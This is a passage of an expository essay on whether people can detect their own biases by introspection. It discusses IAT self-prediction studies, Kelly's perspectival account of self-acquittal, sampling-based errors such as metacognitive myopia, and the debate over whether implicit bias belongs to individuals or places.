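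So these participants knew what method they had used and why it was biased, but didn't accept that it had affected the result. This casts doubt on Nisbett and Wilson's argument that if people were aware of position effects and halo effects in their own judgements, they would correct for them and the effects would disappear. Someone who knows their method is biased has no reason to correct a judgement they still think is fair. Hansen and colleagues' experiments also show how an observer could have an advantage over the participant, since anyone who knew which instructions the participant had received could suspect bias without knowing anything about the participant's thoughts.

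### Predicting one's own associations

Many psychologists used to think that the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a word-pairing test, revealed attitudes that people could not detect by introspection. In 2014 the psychologist Adam Hahn and colleagues tested this by asking people to predict their results on five IATs before taking them. The tests compared Asian, Black and Latino people with White people, celebrities with regular people, and children with adults. *Awareness and Calibration* (Goedderz and Hahn, 2024) gives a median correlation of about 0.65 between a person's predictions and their results.

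The finding has held up well. In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (2024), Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn combined 17 replications and estimated an average correlation of 0.56. It was 0.61 in laboratory studies but 0.37 online. The original author conducted or closely supervised all of the replications, so independent ones would be useful.

These correlations compare a person's five predictions with the same person's five results. They can be high even if people don't know how strong any of their preferences is, as long as they know which are stronger than others. For example, two people might both show a larger preference for White over Black people than for celebrities over regular people, with one person's preferences twice as strong as the other's. If both predict a slight preference on the race test and none on the celebrity test, both have put their own preferences in the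 right order, but nobody could tell from their predictions which of them is more biased.

Goedderz and Hahn pooled results from 359 people who had taken the five tests in Germany. The average correlation between predictions and results was 0.52 within each person, but only 0.21 between people on the same test. The between-person correlation seems to be low partly because people avoided strong words. The prediction scale ran up to "a lot more positive" toward one group, but participants seldom went beyond "slightly more positive", even when they went on to show a large preference. Another 105 people took tests that compared bread with croissants, cake and other baked goods. They used the whole scale, and their between-person correlation was 0.39.

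The same data provide something close to a detection rate. By the usual convention, 1,415 of the results on social groups showed a preference and 380 showed little or none. Participants predicted a preference in the right direction for 56 percent of the 1,415, but they also predicted a preference for 69 percent of the 380. They predicted a preference for 71 percent of all the results, which implies that they predicted one, in either direction, for roughly 72 percent of the 1,415. Their predictions were therefore almost no help in telling whether a preference would appear, which is what people want to know when they ask if they are biased. The cutoff is only a convention, and IAT scores are noisy.

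### Inner access or educated guesses?

Participants could have predicted their results partly by knowing what most people would score. To test this, Goedderz and Hahn paired each participant with a random other participant and used the other person's predictions to predict the participant's results. For social groups, the other person's predictions had an average correlation of 0.42 with the results, compared with 0.52 for participants' own predictions. For baked goods, where tastes vary more, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.41. When the researchers used both sets of predictions together, participants' own were better in all 1,000 random pairings. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, also found that people predicted their results on tests of gender stereotypes better than random others did, although shared knowledge explained part of their accuracy.

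However, comparing people's predictions with a stranger's rules out only guesses that the stranger could also make. People know things about themselves that a stranger does not, such as what they usually buy at the bakery. The philosopher Jules Holroyd argues that people's awareness of their implicit attitudes is observational, meaning that they infer the attitudes from their own behavior. *A Patchier Picture Still* raises the objection that participants predict their results before taking the test, when they can't yet have observed the behavior they are predicting. But they could have observed similar behavior in the past. Someone who remembers feeling nervous around a group of strangers can infer how they will respond to pictures of similar people.

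In a large 2023 study, Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi examined whether people introspect their implicit evaluations, which tests like the IAT measure, or infer them. The follow-up, *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, tests this more directly. In eight experiments with 6,794 people, the researchers created new attitudes toward unfamiliar targets, so participants had no earlier experience or cultural knowledge to draw on. They also pushed participants' implicit evaluations in the opposite direction from their explicit ones, which people state when asked. If participants could introspect their implicit evaluations, their predictions should have followed those evaluations. On average, the predictions instead went in the direction of the explicit evaluations.

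Predictions and implicit evaluations correlated across individuals, but nearly all of the correlation came from people whose two evaluations still pointed the same way. The association was 0.35 among these people and 0.06 among those whose evaluations pointed in opposite directions. A later version is titled *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation*, which shows how far the interpretation has moved from Hahn's.

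These experiments are strong evidence that people can predict their implicit evaluations by inference, and that their predictions fail when the inference misleads them. They don't quite settle whether people can also feel attitudes like prejudice. Someone who has disliked a group for decades may feel a reaction when they see a picture of its members, whereas an attitude formed during an experiment may be too weak to feel. This is hard to test because implicit and explicit evaluations usually agree to some extent for long-standing attitudes, so it's hard to tell whether a correct prediction came from the feeling or from the person's opinions.

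In six studies, Hahn and Gawronski found in *Facing one's implicit biases* that people became more willing to acknowledge bias after predicting how they would respond to pictures of minority groups. Ms. O might have learned more by looking at photographs of male and female applicants and noticing how she reacted.

Not all of these reactions are biases in Kelly's sense, though. The test works the same way for croissants as for racial groups, but a preference for croissants violates no standard of correctness, so someone who predicts it correctly has not discovered a bias.

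### Reporting the weights behind a choice

People's reports are most accurate when they describe how they made a deliberate choice. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants choose 100 times between two homes to rent or two movies. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each person had given each attribute. For example, someone who always takes the larger home is giving all the weight to size. Participants then reported how much they thought each attribute had mattered to them.

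In two experiments with homes, the average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86. In the experiment with movies, it was 0.57. About half of the participants who chose homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. When the researchers described the experiments with homes to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

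Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. They could have weighed everything in detail or taken one or more shortcuts, such as giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about. Between 35 and 47 percent described their method entirely correctly, compared with the roughly 17 percent expected by chance.

Unlike the stocking experiment, this one measured what influenced each individual, so it could show whether people knew how they differed from others. Older studies of this kind assumed that everyone weighed all the attributes in the same thorough way, but Morris and colleagues found that only 40 percent of participants did. A person who accurately reported using a shortcut would therefore have looked mistaken in the older studies.

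Morris and colleagues tested whether an outsider could do as well by showing other people all of a participant's choices and paying them according to how accurately they worked out the weights. The participants were more accurate, even though they weren't paid for accuracy. Their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights as the observers' did for homes, and five times as much for movies.

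Participants may have had other private information, such as memories of earlier house-hunting, but those with more experience of choosing homes or movies were no more accurate. Observers who resembled the participant in age, race and similar respects were also no more accurate than other observers. They should have been if people were relying on theories common in their own social group. Morris and colleagues conclude that people plausibly do introspect some of the process, but accept that their experiments don't prove it.

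However, the conditions favored accurate reports, because every attribute was written in a table and participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. An evaluator like Ms. O has no table that lists "woman" as an attribute. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less aware of less explicit influences, and that in social choices they may not want to know or admit what sways them. They suggest testing whether people can report the effects of subtle visual cues, which are known to alter choices like these. Such an experiment would return to influences like the position of the stockings, but would estimate the effect separately for each person.

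### Which biases people can report

The studies that included a comparison with outsiders had fairly consistent results. The correlations below come from different kinds of analysis, so they are best compared within each row.

| Study | What people reported | Own reports | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nisbett and Wilson | Influences on ratings of intelligence | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Goedderz and Hahn | Pattern of IAT results for social groups | 0.52 | 0.42 |
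| Goedderz and Hahn | Pattern of IAT results for baked goods | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Morris and colleagues | Weights in choosing homes | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Morris and colleagues | Weights in choosing movies | 0.57 | 0.32 |

People's own reports have the clearest advantage over outsiders' guesses where tastes differ, as with cakes and movies. Where nearly everyone responds alike, an outsider can guess a person's responses fairly accurately from general knowledge. Prejudices that are common in a society are therefore the easiest for an outsider to guess. A person who correctly says "I probably favor White people a little" may be reporting a fact about their society as much as one about themselves.

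People are best able to report a bias when it works through a consideration they have in mind as a reason. An employer who puts too much weight on an applicant's university can probably say that the university counted for a lot. People can also tell, to some extent, which of their immediate reactions are stronger, though they may be inferring this from their opinions.

People tend to miss influences that don't look like reasons, such as where an item lies on a table or whether they like the person they are assessing. They are also poor at judging whether their reactions are strong compared with other people's. Even when they know they used a biased method, they may not accept that the result is biased.

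These categories don't match the usual division between conscious and unconscious bias. An employer who knows how much weight they give to a famous university, but wrongly thinks that weight is reasonable, would count as highly accurate in the study of choices. Asked whether they were biased, the employer could still wrongly say no, as Mr. T would.

All of these studies also treat what people report on as a tendency inside them, whether an association, a weight or a susceptibility to some influence. Dr. R, who judges applicants by test scores alone, would report accurately in Morris and colleagues' experiment that the scores get all the weight and gender gets none. An internal duplicate of Dr. R in a society where women have equal access to test preparation would give the same report, and the researchers would mark both as correct. If Dr. R is biased and the duplicate is not, comparing their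 reports with their inner tendencies could not reveal the difference.

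## Why does checking oneself tend to end in acquittal?

According to Kishore's (2024) review of his book, *Thomas Kelly. Bias*, Kelly argues that introspection is itself a biased way of looking for bias, because its errors run mostly in one direction. He thinks people who use it are more likely to conclude that they are unbiased than that they are biased, so they wrongly acquit themselves more often than they wrongly find themselves biased.

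To show that a self-check leans toward acquittal, we need to compare error rates, not just count errors. Suppose that 80 of an evaluator's 100 decisions are biased, and she checks each one by tossing a coin. On average she will wrongly clear 40 biased decisions and wrongly condemn 10 fair ones, but both error rates are 50 percent, so her check favors neither verdict. If she instead cleared 90 percent of her biased decisions and condemned only 5 percent of her fair ones, her check would lean toward acquittal.

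By that measure, the experimental results are mixed. Almost all the shoppers in the stocking experiment acquitted themselves, but many of the students who heard the power saw reported an effect it hadn't had. People who predicted their own results on the Implicit Association Test had a far higher rate of false alarms than of false acquittals, which is the opposite of the pattern Kelly describes.

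These false alarms may not count against Kelly's explanation of why people acquit themselves, though, because it applies to opinions they still hold. People can admit that a noise was distracting, or predict their score on a word-pairing test, without having to think that their present opinion is wrong.

### Judging from inside a view

Kelly argues that attributions of bias are *perspectival*, meaning that our views about a topic influence and constrain our views about who is biased on it. This follows from his definition of bias as a systematic departure from a norm. To check a belief for bias, a person has to compare it with their own view of what the norm requires. They must rely on their own opinion about what is true if the norm is to believe what is true, or on their own assessment of the evidence if the norm is to believe what the evidence supports. Because that opinion or assessment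 is usually what they wanted to check, the belief passes.

Anyone who disagrees will fail the same comparison. A review of the book in Public Discourse quotes Kelly's analogy with a devout student who believes his religion is true but won't say that people of other faiths are wrong. Kelly calls this stance "rationally unstable", because believing a doctrine commits the student to thinking that people who hold incompatible ones are mistaken. Their mistakes count as bias only if they are systematic.

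Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about raising the minimum wage. Both have read the same ten studies, five of which found that earlier increases eliminated many jobs and five that they eliminated few. Ana thinks three of the "many jobs" studies are badly flawed and the other seven are sound, so she supports the increase. Ben thinks three of the "few jobs" studies are flawed and the other seven are sound, so he opposes it.

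Ana checks herself by going back over the studies. The three she rejected still look flawed and the seven she accepted still look sound, so she gives herself ten out of ten. Then she checks Ben. In her view, he accepted three bad studies and rejected three good ones, and all six mistakes exaggerate the job losses. If each mistake were equally likely to exaggerate the losses or play them down, the chance of all six going the same way would be 1 in 32, so Ana concludes that Ben is biased. Ben goes through the same steps, gives himself ten out of ten, and finds that Ana has made six mistakes that all play down the job losses.

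Now suppose Ana has assessed all ten studies correctly. She is then right about herself and Ben, while Ben is wrong about both. Yet they checked themselves in exactly the same way. Anyone who checks this way concludes that they are unbiased, so the check produces no false alarms but also detects no biases.

The example also shows why accusations of bias so often lead to countercharges, another pattern that Kelly (2023) sets out to explain in *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*. If Ana tells Ben he is biased, she relies on an assessment of the studies that he already thinks is skewed. A middle position will look skewed to both of them. If Carla accepts all ten studies, Ana will think she has made three mistakes that exaggerate the losses, and Ben will think she has made three that play them down. The psychologist Lee Ross made the same point about news sources in an interview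 with You Are Not So Smart. He said that if one person thinks the world is black and another thinks it is white, both will think that someone who calls it gray isn't seeing things as they are.

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers*, Ballantyne (2015) recounts a political disagreement between Hilary Putnam, the philosopher who devised Twin Earth, and his colleague Robert Nozick. Putnam decided that a "complex of emotions and judgments" prevented Nozick from seeing what was at stake, and he kept his own views at least partly for that reason. Nozick could presumably have said something similar about Putnam.

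Such diagnoses may also compound over time. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly speculates that "the rich get richer": people with accurate views on a topic tend to judge correctly whom to trust about it, and so form more accurate views. People with biased views tend to trust the wrong sources and become more biased. Ana and Ben could therefore drift further apart, each thinking they were only ignoring unreliable people.

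### How this differs from naive realism

Psychologists had already noticed that people suspect bias in those who disagree with them. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) trace this partly to naive realism, the conviction that one sees things as they are. People with this conviction expect other reasonable people with the same information to agree with them. When someone doesn't, they rule out the facts as the reason, because the facts seem to support their own view. They conclude that the reason lies in the other person, perhaps in their character or in something that distorts their judgement, such as self-interest or pressure from friends.

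Nautilus' *Are You a Naïve Realist?* (2022) recounts that Ross loved to illustrate how people blame others in this way by quoting the comedian George Carlin's observation that, whatever speed you drive at, slower drivers all seem to be idiots and faster ones maniacs.

In the psychologists' account, introspection then strengthens the conviction. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross imagine someone wondering whether Jane's warmth and enthusiasm are clouding their judgement of her plan for reorganizing the sales strategy. This person is unlikely to find any trace of Jane's warmth influencing their thinking, but will find reasons why the plan is good.

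Kishore reports that Kelly considers naive realism an unsatisfactory explanation and thinks his own account does better. In Kelly's view, the pattern is inevitable for anyone who has opinions, whether or not they have illusions about how they formed them. Suppose Ana studies psychology and stops believing that she simply sees the world as it is. She accepts that her brain constructs what she perceives and that her upbringing shaped her politics. If she still thinks the three studies are flawed, she must also think Ben is wrong to accept them. Naive realism can't explain why she still thinks Ben is wrong, because she is no longer a naive realist.

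The two explanations are closer than this suggests. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross call the conviction "inescapable and deep", and they think it survives learning how perception works. They would probably say that Ana has given up naive realism only in theory. They also chose not to define bias, and instead counted influences that people commonly regard as biases. That was enough for studying how susceptible to bias people think they are compared with others, but Kelly needed a definition to derive his result.

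The surveys don't clearly favor either explanation. *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance* reports that the blind spot begins in childhood and appears across cultures. We would expect this if the blind spot came with having opinions, but also if it were an illusion that everyone shares. The blind spot disappeared among students who had read about unconscious influences, which is awkward for Kelly because they presumably kept their opinions. Kelly could reply that the students had conceded only a general susceptibility to bias and hadn't found fault with any particular belief. That seems fair, but it means that the perspectival account can't fully explain how people answer such surveys.

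*Psychological Reflections in the Philosopher's Mirror* (Celniker and Ballantyne, 2024), a commentary on Kelly's book, discusses his treatment of naive realism. Celniker and Ballantyne are largely enthusiastic about his theorizing and hope psychologists will use some of his philosophical refinements to improve their studies of bias. They disagree with him about emergent biases, which a whole can have even though none of its parts is biased. For example, every story in a newspaper might be fair while the choice of stories favors one party. Kelly defends the possibility of emergent biases in his reply, *Bias Defended* (2024). If a person's beliefs can be like the newspaper's stories, someone who is biased overall could check each belief and find nothing wrong.

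### Which biases escape the check?

People do sometimes recognize their own bias. Public Discourse gives the example of a basketball referee who must fix a championship game or terrorists will murder his family. If he obeys, he is biased, and he knows it because he doesn't believe his own calls. A manager who hires a friend while thinking another applicant is better is in a similar position. Both can see that their actions don't match what they think the norm requires.

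The perspectival account applies only when a person uses an opinion to check itself, so it covers beliefs they still hold and standards they still accept. It doesn't cover actions, feelings or former opinions. This fits the finding that people readily admit to procrastinating, since a procrastinator usually agrees that they should have started earlier.

If the manager sincerely believes that the friend is the best applicant, the account applies again. The manager may even realize that friendship has affected this belief and still approve of the belief, like the people in Cusimano and Lombrozo's study of moral reasoning. On Kelly's account, those people noticed an influence but didn't see it as a departure from a norm, which it would have to be to count as a bias.

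Checking oneself against one's current beliefs doesn't guarantee acquittal, because people can believe something without being certain of it. If Ana is 70 percent confident that her assessment of the studies is right and Ben's is wrong, she should allow up to a 30 percent chance that the mistakes are hers. At 51 percent, she would have hardly any reason to think Ben more biased than herself. So the account implies that people should be most inclined to acquit themselves on the questions they feel surest about.

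Ana could also find reason for doubt in the pattern of her conclusions. All three of the studies she rejected count against her side. Each rejection still looks right to her, but unless she thinks that her opponents do worse research, she should be a little suspicious of the pattern. Kelly and Sarah McGrath, in a chapter of Ballantyne and Dunning's *Reason, Bias, and Inquiry* (2022), note that observers usually infer a judge's bias from a pattern of verdicts, because they can't see how the judge reached them. People can draw the same inference about themselves. The evidence is weak in Ana's case, since three studies picked at random from the ten would all fall on the same side one time in six.

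This may be why people admit to bias in general more readily than in a specific judgement, as Ehrlinger and colleagues found. An author can stand by every sentence in a book and still expect the book to contain errors. Likewise, Ana can accept that some of her political opinions are probably biased without being able to name one, because she would already have begun to give up any opinion she recognized as biased.

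The account also doesn't justify every double standard. The reviewer in Public Discourse, who opposes abortion, recalls a colleague asking how he could cover the subject fairly in his ethics class. He asked whether she would wonder the same about a teacher who supported abortion rights. "But that's different," she said, and walked off. Her view of abortion committed her to thinking he was wrong about it, but her question was about fair teaching. People who disagree about abortion can often agree on whether a class heard both sides, so she could have applied that standard to both teachers.

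Some biases escape notice because people don't know what is influencing them, which has little to do with perspective. The shoppers and Ms. O already accepted the standards they were violating, so they would have recognized their biases if they had known what was influencing them. Kelly's account adds only that reconsidering Mary's application won't help Ms. O much, since Mary will probably seem unsuitable again. Mr. T fits the account far better, because he knows what influences him and approves of it.

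This explanation does not depend on the environment. Ana and Ben would still acquit themselves if their biases lay entirely in their heads, because the argument requires only that people use their own views to judge their own views. Kelly accordingly lists externalism and the unreliability of introspection as separate claims in the abstract of his talk. He and McGrath even wrote in their 2022 chapter that, on what seems the most natural way of thinking about biases, a person moved to a very different world would keep all the same biases as long as their psychology stayed fixed. An internalist can therefore accept the perspectival account in full, and externalism needs a separate argument.

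## How can surroundings skew the judgement of someone who reasons well?

An argument for externalism needs cases in which people reason well but their surroundings lead them into systematic error. Suppose the 20 members of a minority group in a town each open a shop, and 10 succeed and 10 fail. The local newspaper reports every failure but only half the successes, so Nora, who knows about the group only from the paper, reads of 5 successes and 10 failures. She estimates that the group's success rate is 33 percent, but the true rate is 50 percent.

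Nora's inference is good. If she has no reason to think these 15 cases are unusual, their success rate is a sensible estimate for the whole group. Leo lives in another town, where the group has only 15 members and the newspaper reports on all of them. He reads the same 15 stories, reasons as Nora does and also arrives at 33 percent, which is correct for his town.

More evidence of the same kind wouldn't help Nora. If the group had 2,000 members, she would read about 500 successes and 1,000 failures and be just as wrong, but more confident. In general, if a share *p* of the group succeeds, and the paper reports a share *s* of successes and *f* of failures, then successes make up *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*) of the stories. For Nora this is 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. She can't work out *s* or *f* from the stories, so she can't discover the problem by rereading them or checking her reasoning.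 This doesn't settle whether she is biased or only misled, but psychologists have found many errors that seem to arise the way hers does.

### Errors that begin in the sample

In *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000), the psychologist Klaus Fiedler proposed a general account of such errors. People can't directly observe how honest a colleague is or how dangerous a habit is, so they infer these things from samples drawn from the world or from memory. The samples tend to be unrepresentative because people see more of what is close to them, notice what stands out and find what they were looking for. In *Sampling in Judgment and Decision Making*, Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell apply this account to a teacher assessing students and a judge assessing guilt. Both can reach biased judgements even when their memory and reasoning are sound, because the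 evidence they received was already skewed.

Not every skewed sample supports externalism, though. If someone mostly remembers a group's failures, the skewed sample is in their own memory, so an internalist can accept that it is a bias.

Jerker Denrell described a subtler case in 2005, in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*. People usually keep seeing those they like and avoid those they don't, so they have fewer chances to revise a bad first impression than a good one. In a simplified example, 100 people each meet a colleague who is pleasant half the time. After one meeting, 50 have a bad impression and avoid the colleague. The other 50 meet the colleague again, and 25 have a bad experience this time. Now 50 people have found the colleague pleasant at no meetings, 25 at half their meetings and 25 at all of them. On average, they think the colleague is pleasant 37.5 percent of the time. If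 all 100 had met the colleague again, the average would have been 50 percent.

Denrell adds that bad impressions are more likely to change when people keep running into each other anyway. In the example, a colleague who shares an office with everyone would get a fair reputation, while an equally pleasant colleague on another floor would not. An admissions evaluator like Ms. O has a similar problem. If she overrates a man and admits him, his results may correct her, but she never sees how Mary, whom she rejected, would have done.

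These people are partly responsible for their own samples, because they chose whom to avoid or reject. The choice may still be reasonable, since few people want to spend more time with someone who seems unpleasant just to check that impression. They can also be fully aware of making this choice without knowing what further meetings would have shown them.

### Judging a country by one's friends

Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2012), in *Social sampling explains apparent biases in judgments of social environments*, tested a sampling explanation on a representative sample of 1,646 Dutch people. Participants placed themselves on seven-level scales for ten characteristics, such as income, health problems and number of friends, then estimated what percentage of Dutch adults were at each level. Three months later, 1,416 of them made the same estimates for their social circle, meaning the adults they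 had met face to face at least twice that year.

On measures where most people in the country were doing well, such as health problems and conflicts with a partner, participants overestimated how many others were doing badly, which made their own position look better than it was. But where most people were doing badly, as with household wealth and number of dates, they underestimated how many were, and their own position looked worse than it was. A wish to feel superior can't explain why they underrated their own standing in wealth.

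Galesic and colleagues proposed that people start from their social circle and move each percentage toward the average for all levels, which is 100 / 7, or 14.3 percent. In their model,

estimate for the country = 14.3 + *s* × (percentage in one's circle − 14.3),

where a lower *s* means more smoothing. With *s* at 0.5, someone who sees 10 percent of their circle at the lowest level of income will estimate about 12 percent for the country.

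Suppose that 40 percent of people in the country have no health problems, and so do 40 percent of a typical person's circle. The model predicts that this person will estimate the national figure at 27 percent, which is far too pessimistic. Someone in poor health may know more people in poor health, so that only 30 percent of their circle have no problems. The model predicts that they will estimate 22 percent, which is even further from the truth. In the study, people who were worse off did make larger errors on most characteristics on which the majority did well.

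The researchers compared their model with a rival in which people know the true distribution but report it with random noise. With *s* fixed at 0.5 in advance, their model fitted the estimates better for all ten characteristics among people who were worse off, and for seven of the ten among people who were better off. They concluded that an "unbiased mind acting within a particular environmental structure" could produce the apparent biases.

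That conclusion slightly overstates the role of the surroundings. The average social circle resembled the country fairly closely, typically differing by about 5 percentage points across the ten characteristics, while estimates of the country were typically off by about 9. If people had assumed that the country was like their friends, the average estimate would have been more accurate. So the overall errors come largely from the smoothing, which happens in people's heads, but the surroundings explain why people in different positions make different errors.

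Smoothing isn't necessarily a fault, however. Galesic and colleagues suggest that it may reflect noise in memory, but that people may also be deliberately allowing for friends' tendency to be alike. That would be sensible, even if it sometimes makes an estimate worse.

### When people know the sample is skewed

Nobody warned Nora about the newspaper, but if people go on trusting a sample after a warning, at least some of the error must be their own. Fiedler thinks this happens often and calls it metacognitive myopia. According to *Metacognitive Myopia*, people can be very sensitive to the information in a sample while taking its validity for granted. Avoiding this takes both monitoring (noticing that the evidence is faulty) and control (adjusting one's judgement to allow for it).

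Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, asked 84 people to imagine choosing a new flatmate. They heard three flatmates describe four applicants. Some points came up more than once in slightly different words, which made applicant B sound better than applicant C, although C had more good points and fewer bad ones. The researchers warned one group about the repetitions and told them, "Do not incorporate these repetitions in your evaluation." Separate participants rated the applicants from descriptions without repeats. The table shows average ratings from 0 to 100.

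| Applicant | Distinct points | Points including repeats | Rating without repeats | Rating with repeats, no warning | Rating with repeats and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 good, 4 bad | 5 good, 5 bad | 46.2 | 51.0 | 47.4 |
| B | 3 good, 3 bad | 7 good, 3 bad | 46.2 | 56.4 | 60.4 |
| C | 4 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 6 bad | 59.1 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| D | 6 good, 2 bad | 6 good, 4 bad | 59.8 | 55.4 | 55.4 |

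Without repeats, people rated C 13 points higher than B. With repeats, they rated B about 8 points higher than C, whether or not they were warned. The warning may have helped a little with A, whose rating moved back toward its level without repeats.

Repetition can mislead people in much the same way as omission. If Nora's newspaper had covered all 20 shops but run every story of failure twice, she would have read 10 reports of success and 20 of failure, so a third would again have been successes. But a listener can notice a repeat, and the researchers made this easier by presenting everything about each applicant together. Nora, however, could not tell from her 15 stories that five others were missing.

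The listeners could reasonably have counted each repeat as confirmation, because it came from a different flatmate. Fiedler and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which the same speaker repeated each point, and the bias remained. In their last experiment, they told some participants that the repeats came from a flatmate with a personal interest in the decision, but even these participants made only superficial corrections.

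Experiments on expert advice come closer to Nora's situation, because the faults lay in how the experts had chosen their cases. In *Metacognitive myopia and the overutilization of misleading advice*, participants estimated health risks, such as the chance that a person addicted to drugs has HIV. They received experts' estimates with sketches of the samples behind them. Some of the samples were seriously biased. For example, suppose that 50 of the 1,000 drug users in a city have HIV. An expert who studies those 50 and another 50 without HIV will find HIV in half the sample, although the true rate is 5 percent.

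Advice strongly affected participants' estimates whether or not the sample behind it was valid. It did so even when participants believed the advice was invalid, or had received a full explanation of what was wrong with it. Being good with numbers made no difference. Having a partner doesn't seem to help either, since Fiedler, Krüger and colleagues (2020) found in *Dyadic judgments based on conflicting samples* that pairs of judges also failed to ignore invalid samples.

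People are sometimes more critical of the information around them. In *People Discount Digital Social Information in Social Sampling*, Hecht, Pachur and Schulze (2024) found that people gave less weight to their online contacts than to their offline ones when estimating how common something is. Doing so is sensible if social media presents a distorted picture.

People may also notice the influence of bad evidence and fail to resist it. *How does explicit reliability guide choices?* describes an experiment in which participants chose between colors using sources of known reliability. Sources with a reliability of only 50 percent, no better than a coin toss, still swayed them. When asked, participants admitted this influence and correctly reported that it grew when more of these sources favored their choice. They could therefore monitor the influence but failed to control it. Perhaps resisting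 it wasn't worth the effort, since it did not significantly reduce their accuracy.

This is a rare case of people accurately reporting an influence that they had reason to reject. But they knew each source's reliability from the start, so they needed introspection only to judge how much a source had influenced them, not whether it should have.

### How much of the error is the person's own?

According to Fiedler, Ackerman and Scarampi, unbiased judgement requires people to assess a sample critically and weight it accordingly. Nora falls short of this standard because she never asked how the newspaper chose its stories, though asking would help her only if she could get an answer.

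If she learns exactly what the newspaper does, she can work out that the true rate is 50 percent. If she then sticks to 33 percent, the whole error of 17 percentage points is her own. If she moves to 40 percent, the remaining 10 points are her own. If she has no way of learning about the newspaper's policy, it is hard to see how any of the error could be her own. Most newspaper readers are somewhere in between, since they know that editors like bad news but not how much this distorts the coverage.

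The experiments on myopia mostly test people who were given the information Nora lacks. The results are good evidence that she might have made much the same mistake if she had known about the policy, but they don't show that she reasoned badly without that information.

Leo is just as uncritical as Nora. He never asked how his newspaper chose its stories either, yet he got the right answer. Myopia may explain why Nora wouldn't correct her error, but it can't explain why she made one and he didn't.

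### Is implicit bias a feature of places?

Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017) argue in *The Bias of Crowds* that implicit bias, which tests like the Implicit Association Test are supposed to measure, is better understood as a feature of situations than of individuals.

Part of their case is that group averages stay stable even when individual scores change. *Local Legislation is Associated With Regional Transgender Attitudes* cites a study in which people took a racial IAT twice, two months apart. Their two scores correlated at only 0.44, compared with 0.88 for the racial preferences they reported when asked, yet the average score hardly changed. Galvan and Payne (2024), in *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism*, add that individual scores only weakly predict discriminatory behavior (correlations of 0.14 to 0.24). Regional averages are much more strongly associated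 with outcomes such as racial disparities in police shootings.

Payne and his colleagues explain both patterns by assuming that the tests measure which associations come most easily to mind. Those associations vary from moment to moment, but a place with large racial inequalities keeps prompting the same ones in whoever is there. Payne and Vuletich (2018) compare implicit bias to a wave passing through a stadium crowd. Knowing whether a wave is coming is more useful for predicting when a group of fans will stand up than knowing how much each fan likes standing.

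One experiment tested nine ways of reducing implicit bias in students on 18 university campuses. All nine worked at first, but the effects disappeared after a delay, and many psychologists concluded that people had gone back to their own entrenched attitudes. *Stability and Change in Implicit Bias* reanalysed data from 4,842 participants and found that the campus averages had returned to their earlier levels but the individuals' scores had not. According to Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, the correlation between earlier and later scores was 0.72 for campuses and 0.25 for individuals. When the researchers randomly reassigned participants to campuses in the data, the campus correlation fell to about the same level as the individual one, so the campuses really did differ.

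In the United States, average implicit bias is also higher today in places where enslaved people made up a larger share of the population in 1860. Payne's slides, *Implicit bias reflects systemic racism*, give the correlation as 0.37 across counties and 0.64 across states. Present-day inequalities, such as segregation and gaps in poverty, partly account for the link.

Galvan and Payne attribute this to minds picking up statistical regularities around them. That makes the people in these places sound like Nora, but her stories misrepresented her town, whereas someone who associates a group with poverty in a place where the group is poor has noticed something true. If they make a mistake, it is to treat the poverty as a sign of what members of the group are like.

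In *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* (2020), the psychologists Connor and Evers replied to the bias-of-crowds argument. They think implicit bias is a property of individuals and that the tests measure it badly. Averaging removes most of the measurement error, so averages will look stable even if the situation doesn't affect anyone's score.

A calculation shows how little real difference between places is needed. Suppose that lasting differences between individuals on the same campus account for 24 percent of the variance in scores (a measure of how spread out they are), differences between campuses for 1 percent, and noise for the other 75 percent. The correlation between an individual's earlier and later scores is then 0.25. If each campus average covers the same 250 students both times, the correlation between averages is

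(0.01 + 0.24 / 250) / (0.01 + 0.99 / 250) = 0.79.

These invented figures come close to the real correlations, even though the campus accounts for almost none of the variation between people. The result would be the same whether something on a campus raises everyone's score or students who are slightly more biased tend to enroll there.

Connor and Evers made a similar point with days of the week. In data from a public website, average implicit bias was highest on Sundays and lowest on Fridays, and this pattern was stable, with a correlation of 0.95. Yet the day accounted for only 0.01 percent of the variance in individual scores, while a person's previous scores accounted for 6 percent. So the stable averages are not a good reason to think that implicit bias is mainly a feature of the day of the week.

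In their 2021 reply, Payne and colleagues accept that averaging removes noise and say their model always included this. They disagree with their critics about what the averages mean. They argue that if people leaving one film are more frightened than people leaving others, we can call the film scary even though the fear is in the audience. This is fair, but we can tell that the film caused the fear because the audience weren't frightened when they went in. A regional average alone can't show whether a place made its residents biased or attracted people who already were. Following people who move would help, since their scores should drift toward the new local average if the place matters most.

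It is also unclear whether noise explains why individual scores are so unstable. Payne and Vuletich argue that it can't, because even tests whose items agree well on a single occasion give different results weeks later. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2024) reanalyzed six datasets of 2,036 people who had each taken a test of racial bias twice, using statistical models to separate people's associations from their ability to respond accurately. That ability was fairly stable, but the associations were not, and the researchers concluded that the associations either depend on context or are stable but hard to measure. This leaves the dispute open, though both sides accept that individuals and situations each make some difference.

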